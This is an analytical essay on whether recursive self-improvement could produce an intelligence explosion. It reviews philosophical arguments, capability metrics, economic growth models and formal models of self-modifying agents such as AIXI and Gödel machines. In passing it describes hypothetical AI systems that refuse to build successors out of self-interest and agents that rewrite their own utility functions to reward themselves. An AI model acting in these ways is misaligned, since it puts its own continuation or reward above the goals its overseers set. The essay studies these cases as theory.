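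His main evidence for the thesis is that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. He suggests that Alan Turing wasn't vastly more intelligent than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. The example shows that a little more ability can produce a much more useful invention, but it is poor evidence for proportionality because Turing's computer wasn't more intelligent than Turing and couldn't design a successor.

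Chalmers also argues that designers aren't limited to small modifications of existing systems. A process that makes only small improvements can get stuck at a design that no small change would improve, even when much better designs exist. An intelligent designer can notice a promising design that is very different from the current one and move directly to it. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to avoid some dead ends that would trap evolution, but not to expect every generation to make equally large gains.

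A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of Good's argument that has the same form. A superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass all existing teachers at teaching. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubts that ordinary teacher training could produce a superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, especially as they approach the limits of the human brain. AI design may differ from teaching in both respects, but anyone who rejects the parody and accepts Good's argument needs a reason to think that it does.

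David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that claims of sustained rapid growth lack sufficient support. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply in *Rebooting the singularity* that a weaker version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. Chalmers had made the related point that even if intelligence rises only a limited amount, a large increase in speed could produce some of the effects of an explosion.

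### Obstacles to the abilities people care about

Even if some ability explodes, others may not improve with it. For example, programming ability might improve enormously without any improvement in the ability to solve social problems. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle and considers it an open question how closely different abilities will rise together. He warns that correlations among human abilities may not hold in artificial systems, so the positive manifold in human test scores doesn't establish that an AI's abilities would rise together.

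He replies that it is enough for G to track H′, the capacity to build systems that have H, rather than H itself. For example, great designers may be no happier than anyone else, but they may be better at designing happy systems. This makes the requirement easier to meet, and the same reasoning applies to many other abilities. A programming system that is bad at biology might be able to build an excellent biologist. But it would also have to choose to build one, and H′ could still fail to rise with G.

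Chalmers thinks systems are most likely to fall short of an explosion because they, or the people in charge of them, don't use their abilities. People might prevent the development of AI+, or resources might run out. An AI+ system might realise that building a successor is against its interests. Good had discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. This would overcome a fear of being replaced, but not a general reluctance to change. None of these possibilities depends on the definition of intelligence.

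### Can the argument leave intelligence undefined?

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter complained that Chalmers hadn't addressed what it would mean for intelligence to explode. Hutter offered a more careful account of intelligence and distinguished an explosion of intelligence from one of speed. He imagined minds living in a virtual world that runs faster and faster. If the minds and their world speed up together, someone outside might see an explosion, while the inhabitants may notice only that the physical world outside seems to slow down.

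Chalmers had stipulated that speed alone doesn't count as intelligence, but in his reply he concedes that the boundary is hard to draw. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It seems far beyond any human, even if it only thinks faster. He suggests distinguishing faster hardware from better algorithms, and then deciding which improvements to call "intelligence".

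Hutter's complaint is fair to the first version of Chalmers's argument, which assumes that a suitable measure of intelligence exists. It is less damaging to the version with G and H, which requires only abilities that can be compared. The blog post *the singularity overview and framework* (2012) accordingly calls the dispute over general intelligence a "red herring". The post is right about the argument's logic, but whether the premises are true still depends on what G is. Programming ability is a plausible choice for G because building AI systems involves programming, but memory for digits is not. A score with a maximum, such as the Legg–Hutter score, is also not a plausible choice if the argument requires a hundredfold rise from a starting point well above zero.

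A badly chosen definition can also make the conclusion false for reasons that hardly matter. Selmer Bringsjord, another commentator, argued that AI++ is impossible because ordinary computers can't create machines that compute things no ordinary computer can. Chalmers replied that people, apes and mice differ greatly in intelligence without differing in this respect, so AI++ could be an ordinary computer too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure devised by humans would reflect human concerns. Chalmers answered that an explosion in something humans care about would still be enormously important.

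Several recent economic models avoid the difficulty by modelling growth in computational efficiency, which is much easier to measure than intelligence. Higher efficiency lets more AI researchers run on the same computers and look for further gains. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", and notes that an explosion of intelligence itself still has to be modelled. A thousandfold gain in efficiency alone would let a thousand copies of a researcher run where one ran before, but no copy would be a better researcher than the original. Ord regards the efficiency models as a rough lower bound on what might happen, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

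## Can self-improvement be modelled as growth in a single number?

Chalmers's proof needs each system to surpass its creator by at least a fixed proportion. Whether it does can depend on the scale, and statisticians commonly distinguish three kinds:

- An **ordinal** scale gives only an order. The runner who came first beat the one who came second, but their positions don't show by how much.
- An **interval** scale also has equal steps, but its zero is arbitrary. A day at 20°C is ten degrees warmer than one at 10°C, but not twice as warm, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.
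- A **ratio** scale has a natural zero. A 20-kilogram bag is twice as heavy as a 10-kilogram bag in any unit.

### What survives a change of scale

Suppose four successive systems score 1, 2, 4 and 8, each double the one before. The base-2 logarithms of those scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which rise by 1 each time. On the logarithmic scale the last step is a gain of only 50 per cent, and later gains keep shrinking, so the same systems meet Chalmers's condition on one scale and fail it on the other. If the scores only rank the systems, neither scale is better than the other, and there is no fact about whether the gains are really proportional.

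The order of the systems stays the same, because the fourth system is the best on both scales. The date at which a system first reaches some level also stays the same. A prediction that a machine will design a particular chip by 2030 doesn't depend on the scale.

Growth that becomes infinite survives some changes of scale but not others. Let A = 1/(1 − t), where t is the time in years:

| t | A | Natural logarithm of A | A/(1 + A) |
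|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Approaching 1 | Infinite | Infinite | 1 |

All three columns describe the same system. The infinity is alarming only if A measures something in the world. If A were the number of theorems a machine proves per day, it could not become infinite, so the model would have to fail before the end of the year.

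The Legg–Hutter score is bounded, like the last column. An agent whose score rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999 improves by 10 per cent and then by less than 1 per cent. But at each step it gains nine-tenths of the reward it was still missing, so on the scale 1/(1 − score) it goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000. The upper limit therefore doesn't rule out an explosion in what the agent can do, but an explosion wouldn't appear as unlimited growth in the score.

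Time causes a similar problem, which is why Hutter separated an explosion of speed from one of intelligence. The Legg–Hutter formula measures time in cycles of action and reward, not seconds, so a copy of an agent that makes the same choices 1,000 times faster has the same score, even though it might prove 1,000 times as many theorems per day. Speed can even grow without limit in a finite time while problem-solving ability stays the same. Suppose minds need two years of thinking to design a computer twice as fast as the one they run on, and each new computer makes them quicker but no better at solving problems. The first design takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

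### Three scales in current use

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The index's zero is set by convention, so it is closest to an interval scale. GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro, released seven months later in March 2026, scores about 159, but this doesn't mean the later model is 6 per cent more capable.

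The research organisation METR uses a more concrete unit. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time the task takes people. In AXRP's podcast episode *47* (2026), David Rein of METR gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes. Hours have a natural zero, so it makes sense to say that one model's horizon is twice another's, but this doesn't mean the model is twice as capable.

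*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people half an hour were barely harder for the systems than those that took two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The measured trend is less sensitive to error than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent.

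The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, while the ECI has risen roughly in a straight line. Both trends describe the same progress if each doubling of the horizon adds about the same number of points to the ECI. Comparisons of trends therefore usually use the logarithm of the horizon. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on both that scale and the ECI around the time reasoning models arrived. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, based on a benchmark that gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools.

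The cause of an acceleration can't be inferred from an index alone. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun that year and continued since, argues that the rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help with AI development. But nobody explained OpenAI's that way, when agents were much weaker, and both could be the one-off effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes.

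### The faster fall in pretraining loss

The third scale measures how well a model predicts text before any such practice. At each point in a text it hasn't seen, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

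Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress among AI companies and published OpenAI's figures. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The results cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity itself went from falling 2 per cent a year to falling 14 per cent, so the acceleration appears on both scales.

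The faster fall in loss is still surprising, because scaling laws predict that steadily multiplying computing power will produce smaller and smaller falls. These laws relate loss to computing power by a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fixed percentage of the loss that training can still remove. AI help with research could explain the faster fall, but so could a backlog of research released all at once. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that the company's president described the model released around the break in the trend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, ordinary human research would have produced a flat stretch and then a steep drop.

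The data may also exaggerate the break. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. It also raises the concern that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, which can change the loss without any change in ability. However, the post expresses doubt that the break is an artefact.

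A larger limitation is that loss can stay the same while ability rises a lot. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, therefore recommends using loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but not as the only basis for a limit on AI development.

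The scales can also disagree in the other direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December on why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while the ECI didn't. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer. Loss, the ECI and the time horizon therefore measure different things, and anyone claiming that self-improvement is accelerating has to specify which of them they mean.

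### Models of research productivity

The economic models of efficiency growth don't need a scale of intelligence. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers of a given quality a fixed stock of computers can run. This is a ratio scale, since twice the S means twice the researchers. In a standard model of innovation, software improves at the rate

dS/dt = c × L^λ × S^(1−β)

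where L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve.

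Once AI does all the research, L is proportional to S. Replacing L with S makes dS/dt proportional to S^(λ+1−β), and dividing by S gives a percentage growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). So growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. In the table, the first doubling of S takes 12 months:

| λ − β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings |
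|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 75 years |

In the top row, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so S becomes infinite after about 41 months unless λ or β changes. In the bottom row, AI does all the research and every system improves on the last, but there is no explosion.

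Yudkowsky had made this comparison in less mathematical terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He called the central quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking power a system gains by using what it has to improve itself. He took human evolution as evidence that returns can stay high, because modest changes to our ancestors' brains led to very large gains in ability. This is evidence about how ability responds to better brains, but it is weaker evidence about β, because we can't tell from evolution how fast AI researchers will run out of good ideas.

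### Estimating the returns

Researchers often combine the two exponents into one number, r = λ/β, which must exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains the usual estimate, which divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. This works because growth can stay steady only if the extra labour exactly offsets the increasing difficulty. If inputs double every year and efficiency doubles 1.4 times a year, r is 1.4.

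The threshold of 1 applies only if S counts researchers. Measuring software by S² instead would double its growth rate, and so double the estimate of r, without changing the number of researchers. The threshold would then be 2. An estimate that uses benchmark points or training efficiency therefore needs a further argument about how many researchers each gain is equivalent to.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes from past efficiency gains that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than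 ten. These estimates are judgements based on uncertain values of r, and they describe an explosion that eventually fizzles out.

In a later article, Davidson gives a reason why estimates of r might be too high. Some algorithms help more as training runs get larger, so part of their measured benefit comes from additional computing power, which would be nearly constant in an explosion driven by software alone. In his invented example, new algorithms need 3.3 times less computation than old ones in larger training runs, but only 2.5 times less at the original scale. He considers the correction small, but in that example it would lower r by about a quarter, enough to reduce an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9. The correction could therefore matter if the true value is near the threshold.

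Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate software from the abilities it produces. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. Each of these two effects is measured as the percentage change in one that follows from a 1 per cent change in the other, and the strength of the loop is their product. They then add the direct effect of past discoveries on the next ones, which is 1 − β in the equation above. If the total exceeds 1, growth accelerates without more people or computers. Historical studies put the direct effect below 1, so this acceleration requires a loop strong enough to raise the total above 1.

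When they calibrated the model on the ECI, they found that each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for AI progress to be self-sustaining. Their rough estimate of the actual increase since the launch of coding agents is about 9 per cent per point. Over ten points, productivity would grow about fourfold at the 15 per cent rate, but only about 2.4 times at 9 per cent. By this calculation AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, though the return per point has been rising. The comparison assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the index. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and identifies the effect of greater capability on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link.

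Chalmers's correlation obstacle has a counterpart in this model. Narrow abilities, such as optimising training code, could improve quickly while the broad ones that matter to the economy improve slowly. Software could also keep getting more efficient while capability approaches a ceiling.

### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers also need computers for their experiments, and the simple model leaves these out. How much this matters depends on whether thinking can substitute for experiments. Suppose the number of researchers rises 1,000-fold while computing power for experiments stays the same, and that the two were equally important to begin with:

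| How progress combines researchers and experiments | Increase in progress |
|---|---|
| Either can fully replace the other (ordinary average) | About 500 times |
| Each partly replaces the other (geometric mean) | About 32 times |
| Neither replaces the other well (harmonic mean) | About 2 times |
| Both are needed in fixed proportions (the smaller of the two) | No increase |

In the third case, even infinitely many researchers could at most double the rate of progress. An explosion might begin but would soon stop, because λ would fall towards zero as the number of researchers grew.

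Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to try to find out which case is closest to the truth. They fitted two versions of a production function, a formula that relates research output to labour and computing power, and the two versions gave different results. Four companies over a decade provide little data, and none of them has ever had 1,000 times as many researchers per computer as the others.

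Forethought responds that better algorithms also make experiments and training runs more efficient, so a fixed stock of computers can run more of them over time. This weakens the bottleneck when a small experiment can stand in for a large one, but helps less when researchers have to test an idea at the full scale of the latest models.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes the claim that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent concept and disputes only the growth. He points out that exponential growth can be too slow, since at 2 per cent a year a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years. Many proponents assume growth that is faster than exponential. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises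 a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such claims are extraordinary and require extraordinary evidence. He compares them with a 1960 forecast that the world's population, then growing faster than exponentially, would become infinite in 2026.

The growth models partly address this by deriving acceleration from λ and β instead of assuming it. But they depend on those values holding for a long time, so his complaint about Chalmers's example of Turing applies here too. One favourable observation from the early days of a field, before anyone has used up the easy ideas, can't show that returns will stay high.

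His second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. The models already include such diminishing returns, as β. On one reading, his figures give an r of about 5, because effort doubled about 4 times while the number of transistors doubled more than 21 times. The threshold of 1 for an explosion doesn't apply to this r, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do the work of twice as many chip designers.

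Perhaps his best objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities it depends on. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in weather prediction, protein folding, and Elo ratings for chess and Go.

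Part of this result comes from the choice of scale. Elo is an interval scale based on a logarithm. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now a candidate. But neither odds nor hours are obviously units of intelligence, and the computing power used to train leading language models has also grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. His opponents need a measure on which each gain in AI produces a large enough gain in AI research, and an exponential curve doesn't establish that.

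Thorstad's remaining objections concern bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine-tenths of a process can become instantaneous and the rest can't speed up, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. It also takes time to produce chips and energy and to build factories. This is a weaker objection to an explosion in software alone, which by definition uses existing computers. Such an explosion would still eventually stop, and Thorstad's arguments are more persuasive against growth over many orders of magnitude than against what Forethought considers likely, which is a few years' worth of progress compressed into a shorter time.

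### Feedback and the speed of progress

Burtsev models self-improvement with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each infected person infects. Capability, x, is the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become, so halving every cost raises x by about 0.69. Burtsev calls it a local measure of research ability and not a universal scale of intelligence. The reproduction number is

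R = χ × a / σ

where a is how much an increase in x raises later research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further research gets harder. If a is 0.6, half the gain survives and σ is 0.2, R is 1.5. When R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and when it is below 1 the effect dies away.

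Because x is a logarithm, the threshold is about percentage growth. If R is exactly 1 and gains feed back without delay, costs fall by a steady percentage each year. The amount of research a dollar buys then rises by a larger amount each year, which someone using a different scale might call acceleration.

Extra money or staff can speed up progress without changing R. The length of a development cycle doesn't change R either, but it limits how quickly gains can compound. If R is 1.5 and each improvement takes half a year to lead to better research, the extra progress takes at least about ten months to double, however many researchers there are.

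Burtsev also assumes a frontier that research approaches but can't pass without a new paradigm. Near it, σ rises without limit and R falls towards zero. The simulations place AGI halfway to the frontier and ASI four-fifths of the way:

| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 (R always below 1) | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
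| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured a or χ, so the dates aren't forecasts. In the second row, even feedback too weak to amplify itself brings ASI forward by 22 years. In the third row, R rises only slightly above 1 and drops below it again well before AGI, yet the time to ASI falls by about three-quarters.

A steep capability curve is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplifying improvement. Heavy spending can produce one while R is below 1, and a system whose R has just passed 1 may look like any other fast-moving project. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would have to estimate, over several development cycles, how much each gain in AI raises research productivity and how much harder the next gain has become.

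## What must a formal model of a self-modifying agent contain?

The growth models treat AI research as a few quantities that feed into one another, and contain no system that examines itself, considers a change and decides whether to make it. A model of that process has to put the agent in a world that can alter it, limit its computation so that it has something to gain from changing itself, and specify how it judges a change before making it. AIXI, the agent with the highest Legg–Hutter score, has neither a world that can alter it nor any limit on its computation.

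### Why AIXI can't improve itself

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can rewire the player's brain. Likewise, AIXI's observations affect which actions it takes, but nothing can change the rule it uses to choose them. It could consider an environment where rewards stop after someone hits its computer with a hammer, but not one where the blow changes how it makes decisions.

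AIXI also has nothing to gain from better code, because with unlimited computation a faster algorithm would lead to the same choices. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself incomputable, so it has no accurate hypothesis about a world in which a copy of it is running or an engineer is building one.

The most direct repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions and everything else as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can ruin its predictions, even in a very simple environment that repeats each action, 0 or 1, back to the agent as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability the repaired agent assigns to the correct sequence of rewards falls towards zero. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the problem in environments without randomness. These action sequences are specially chosen worst cases, and nobody knows whether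 the agent would ever produce one by its own choices.

### Putting the agent inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts AIXI with an embedded agent, which is made of the same kind of parts as the world around it. Having parts lets the agent improve itself but also makes good decisions harder to define. The agent is smaller than its world, so it can't store a complete model of that world. It may also be able to predict its own choices, which interferes with comparing them.

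For example, suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and looks for proofs about the result of each choice. If it proves "if I take the $10, I get nothing", it will take the $5. The statement is then true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple agent that always finds such a proof and takes the $5 if it searches for long enough.

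Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further than most in putting the agent inside the world. In their *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), the world runs the agent's program at each step and produces the next program, which may be the same, better or broken. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives their equation for the value of a history of programs π₁ to πₜ:

V(π₁…πₜ) = Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁…πₜ) × [γₜ₊₁ × u(π₁…πₜ₊₁) + V(π₁…πₜ₊₁)]

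The sum runs over every program that could come next. For each one, ρ is the probability that the world produces it, u is the utility of the history up to that point, and γ is a discount for time. The best agent is the highest-value starting program that is short enough to fit on the available hardware.

Suppose a program that leaves itself alone will earn 7 points at the next step. If it makes a risky edit, the next program has an 80 per cent chance of earning 10 points and a 20 per cent chance of earning none. Counting only that step, the edit earns 8 points on average, so the program that makes it has the higher value. Self-improvement is then an event in the world, like any other consequence of the agent's actions.

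This repair gives up any account of ρ, which amounts to the universe we live in. AIXI starts with a probability for every environment and learns from its observations, whereas Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into ρ. Without an account of ρ, nobody can work out which program is best. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that the model makes too few assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence. The value of the starting program also includes the expected results of all its later changes, just as the Legg–Hutter score includes everything an agent will ever learn.

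Being inside the world can even reverse the ranking of agents. Orseau and Ring constructed an environment that tampers with the agent's memory so that any agent following a fixed rule gets no reward, while an agent that picks at random from four actions gets an expected reward of 1/4.

Reflective AIXI, which researchers at MIRI developed, keeps more of the original theory. It relies on an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. The oracle avoids paradoxes by sometimes answering at random, for instance when a program asks what it is about to do and then does the opposite. The oracle lets the agent consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a program can approximate such an oracle increasingly well the longer it runs. But they say it is unclear how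 reflective AIXI would treat recursive self-improvement, because it still has unlimited computation.

Hibbard considers an agent with limited computing power. It can't use a small computer to work out what it would decide with a large one, so it can't calculate the benefit of an upgrade directly. He proposes that the agent learn a model of itself from its own history. If it did better after earlier increases in memory, it can predict that another increase will help. However, it can't reliably judge changes unlike any it has already experienced.

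He also ran a small experiment in which extra resources compounded. Two programs repeatedly played a game in which one wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. Each used a table to predict its opponent, and its table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually took all the memory and the other never recovered. More frequent random choices made the contest stable, because they left the stronger program less to predict.

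### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

The best-known formal design for a self-improving program is the Gödel machine, from Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. Its name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves. The machine changes its code only when it has proved that the change is worthwhile:

1. The designer gives it a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect during the rest of its life. The function also takes account of the cost of computation.
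2. The designer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, whatever is known about the environment, and the machine's own starting code. This isn't circular, because a program can contain enough information to print itself.
3. The machine runs two programs. One deals with the environment, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs by testing short programs that generate them.
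4. The proof searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it at a particular time will bring higher utility than leaving the current code in place.
5. When it finds one, the machine checks that the time hasn't passed and hands control to the replacement, which can rewrite all the software, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its code in place, it keeps searching, so the proof must account for better rewrites that it might find later. Suppose the machine has 100 days left and earns 1 point a day. It finds a rewrite that would earn 2 points a day but delete the proof searcher. If it waited 10 days, it would find another rewrite that earns 5 points a day. Switching now brings 200 points, while waiting brings 10 + 450 = 460, so the machine can't prove from sound axioms that it should switch. If the first rewrite kept the searcher and the machine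 still found the second one on day 10, switching now would bring 20 + 450 = 470 points, so it would be worthwhile.

Schmidhuber calls such a switch "globally optimal". His theorem is that, if the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for its proof searcher to find something else. This compares the switch only with what that searcher would find, not with every possible program, so the result is narrower than "globally optimal" suggests. Consistency is also too weak an assumption, because consistent axioms can still be false. If the designer misdescribed how the environment gives rewards, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite was beneficial.

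The machine must also ignore any change that it can't prove useful, even if the change would be an improvement. Gödel showed that every consistent set of axioms capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would run out of time and memory. Schmidhuber responds that if there is no proof that a change is useful, "humans cannot do much either". This is unconvincing, since engineers constantly adopt changes because they worked in tests. A Gödel machine can use test results too, but only if its axioms allow it to prove something about expected reward from them.

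Finding proofs could also take far too long. Schmidhuber shows that the initial search is slower than using the best method of proof from the start by at most a constant factor. But that factor is one divided by the probability that the search initially gives to the best method, so if the probability is 2^−100, the search could take about 10³⁰ times as long. A proof about the proof searcher itself could reduce the delay, but only once the machine had found it.

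When Schmidhuber presented Gödel machines as well on the way to an intelligence explosion, Chalmers noted that their implementation lagged far behind the theory. He asked for evidence that a version capable of causing an explosion was practically possible within a century. More recent coding agents inspired by the design replace its proofs with tests.

The Gödel machine needs a utility function but no definition of intelligence. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine starts with AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI whose set-up phase is very long. If the environment gives a reward for each press of a lever, a short proof can show that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing. The change raises its utility, but a program that only presses a lever would have a very low Legg–Hutter score. A Gödel machine becomes more intelligent only if it can prove that greater intelligence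 is a good way to increase its utility.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

Suppose a machine acts only when it has proved that an action is good. It is trying to build a successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule but finds proofs much faster. It can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because it would have to do all the successor's reasoning itself. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a driver who plans a route through a new city and trusts their future self to handle each turn of the wheel.

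The machine can't prove that whatever its own axioms prove is true, so it can't use that claim to conclude that a successor that acts only on proofs will take good actions. According to Löb's theorem, if a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove this claim for every statement could prove it for "1 = 2", and so could prove that 1 = 2, which would make all its proofs worthless.

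This is the Löbian obstacle. One way around it is to give the successor weaker axioms, which the original machine can prove trustworthy. But each successor would have to do the same for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Alexander's chain of mathematical machines declined in a similar way.

Trusting the successor without a reason leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day. Each day it trusts a later version of itself to press the button, so it waits, and no version ever does. Demski and Garrabrant report that existing solutions cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough result.

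The obstacle may also affect the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine could easily prove that doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher is worthwhile. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if those rewrites are good, and proving this in general seems to require the machine to trust its own future proofs.

The Löbian obstacle limits how certain an agent can be, before it builds any successors, that they will act well. It doesn't rule out self-improvement, because a company that chooses its next model by testing it doesn't need a proof that the model will act well.

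### Whether an agent would want to change itself

A model also needs to explain why an agent would modify itself. Hibbard proves that an agent already following the best possible plan according to its current utility function won't replace that plan, because it judges alternatives by the same function. The proof assumes that the agent can find the best plan. An agent with limited computation often can't, so it might benefit from changing itself.

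In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter show that the decision depends on how the agent values the future. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for each room it cleans, and can clean five rooms a day. It could also rewrite its utility function to give itself 100 points a day for doing nothing. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent:

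| Agent | How it judges the rewrite | Value of rewriting | Value of not rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have afterwards | 100 | 5 |
| Ignorant | By its current utility function, assuming its behaviour won't change | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its current utility function, predicting that it will stop cleaning | 0 | 5 |

The hedonistic robot makes the change. The ignorant one sees no difference between the options, so it could make the change by accident. The realistic one refuses. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function.

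"Harmless" here means that the agent keeps pursuing its original goal, which might be bad. The same standard would allow a realistic robot with limited ability to accept an upgrade that let it clean six rooms a day. All three robots could be equally good at cleaning and at programming, so measuring those abilities wouldn't reveal which of them would improve itself.

Judging a change by current standards is harder when it affects the agent's beliefs. Hibbard points out that an agent can't use its existing model of the world to calculate the benefit of a more accurate one, because the existing model supplies the predictions. In his design, the agent automatically improves its model by learning from past observations, rather than choosing to do so.

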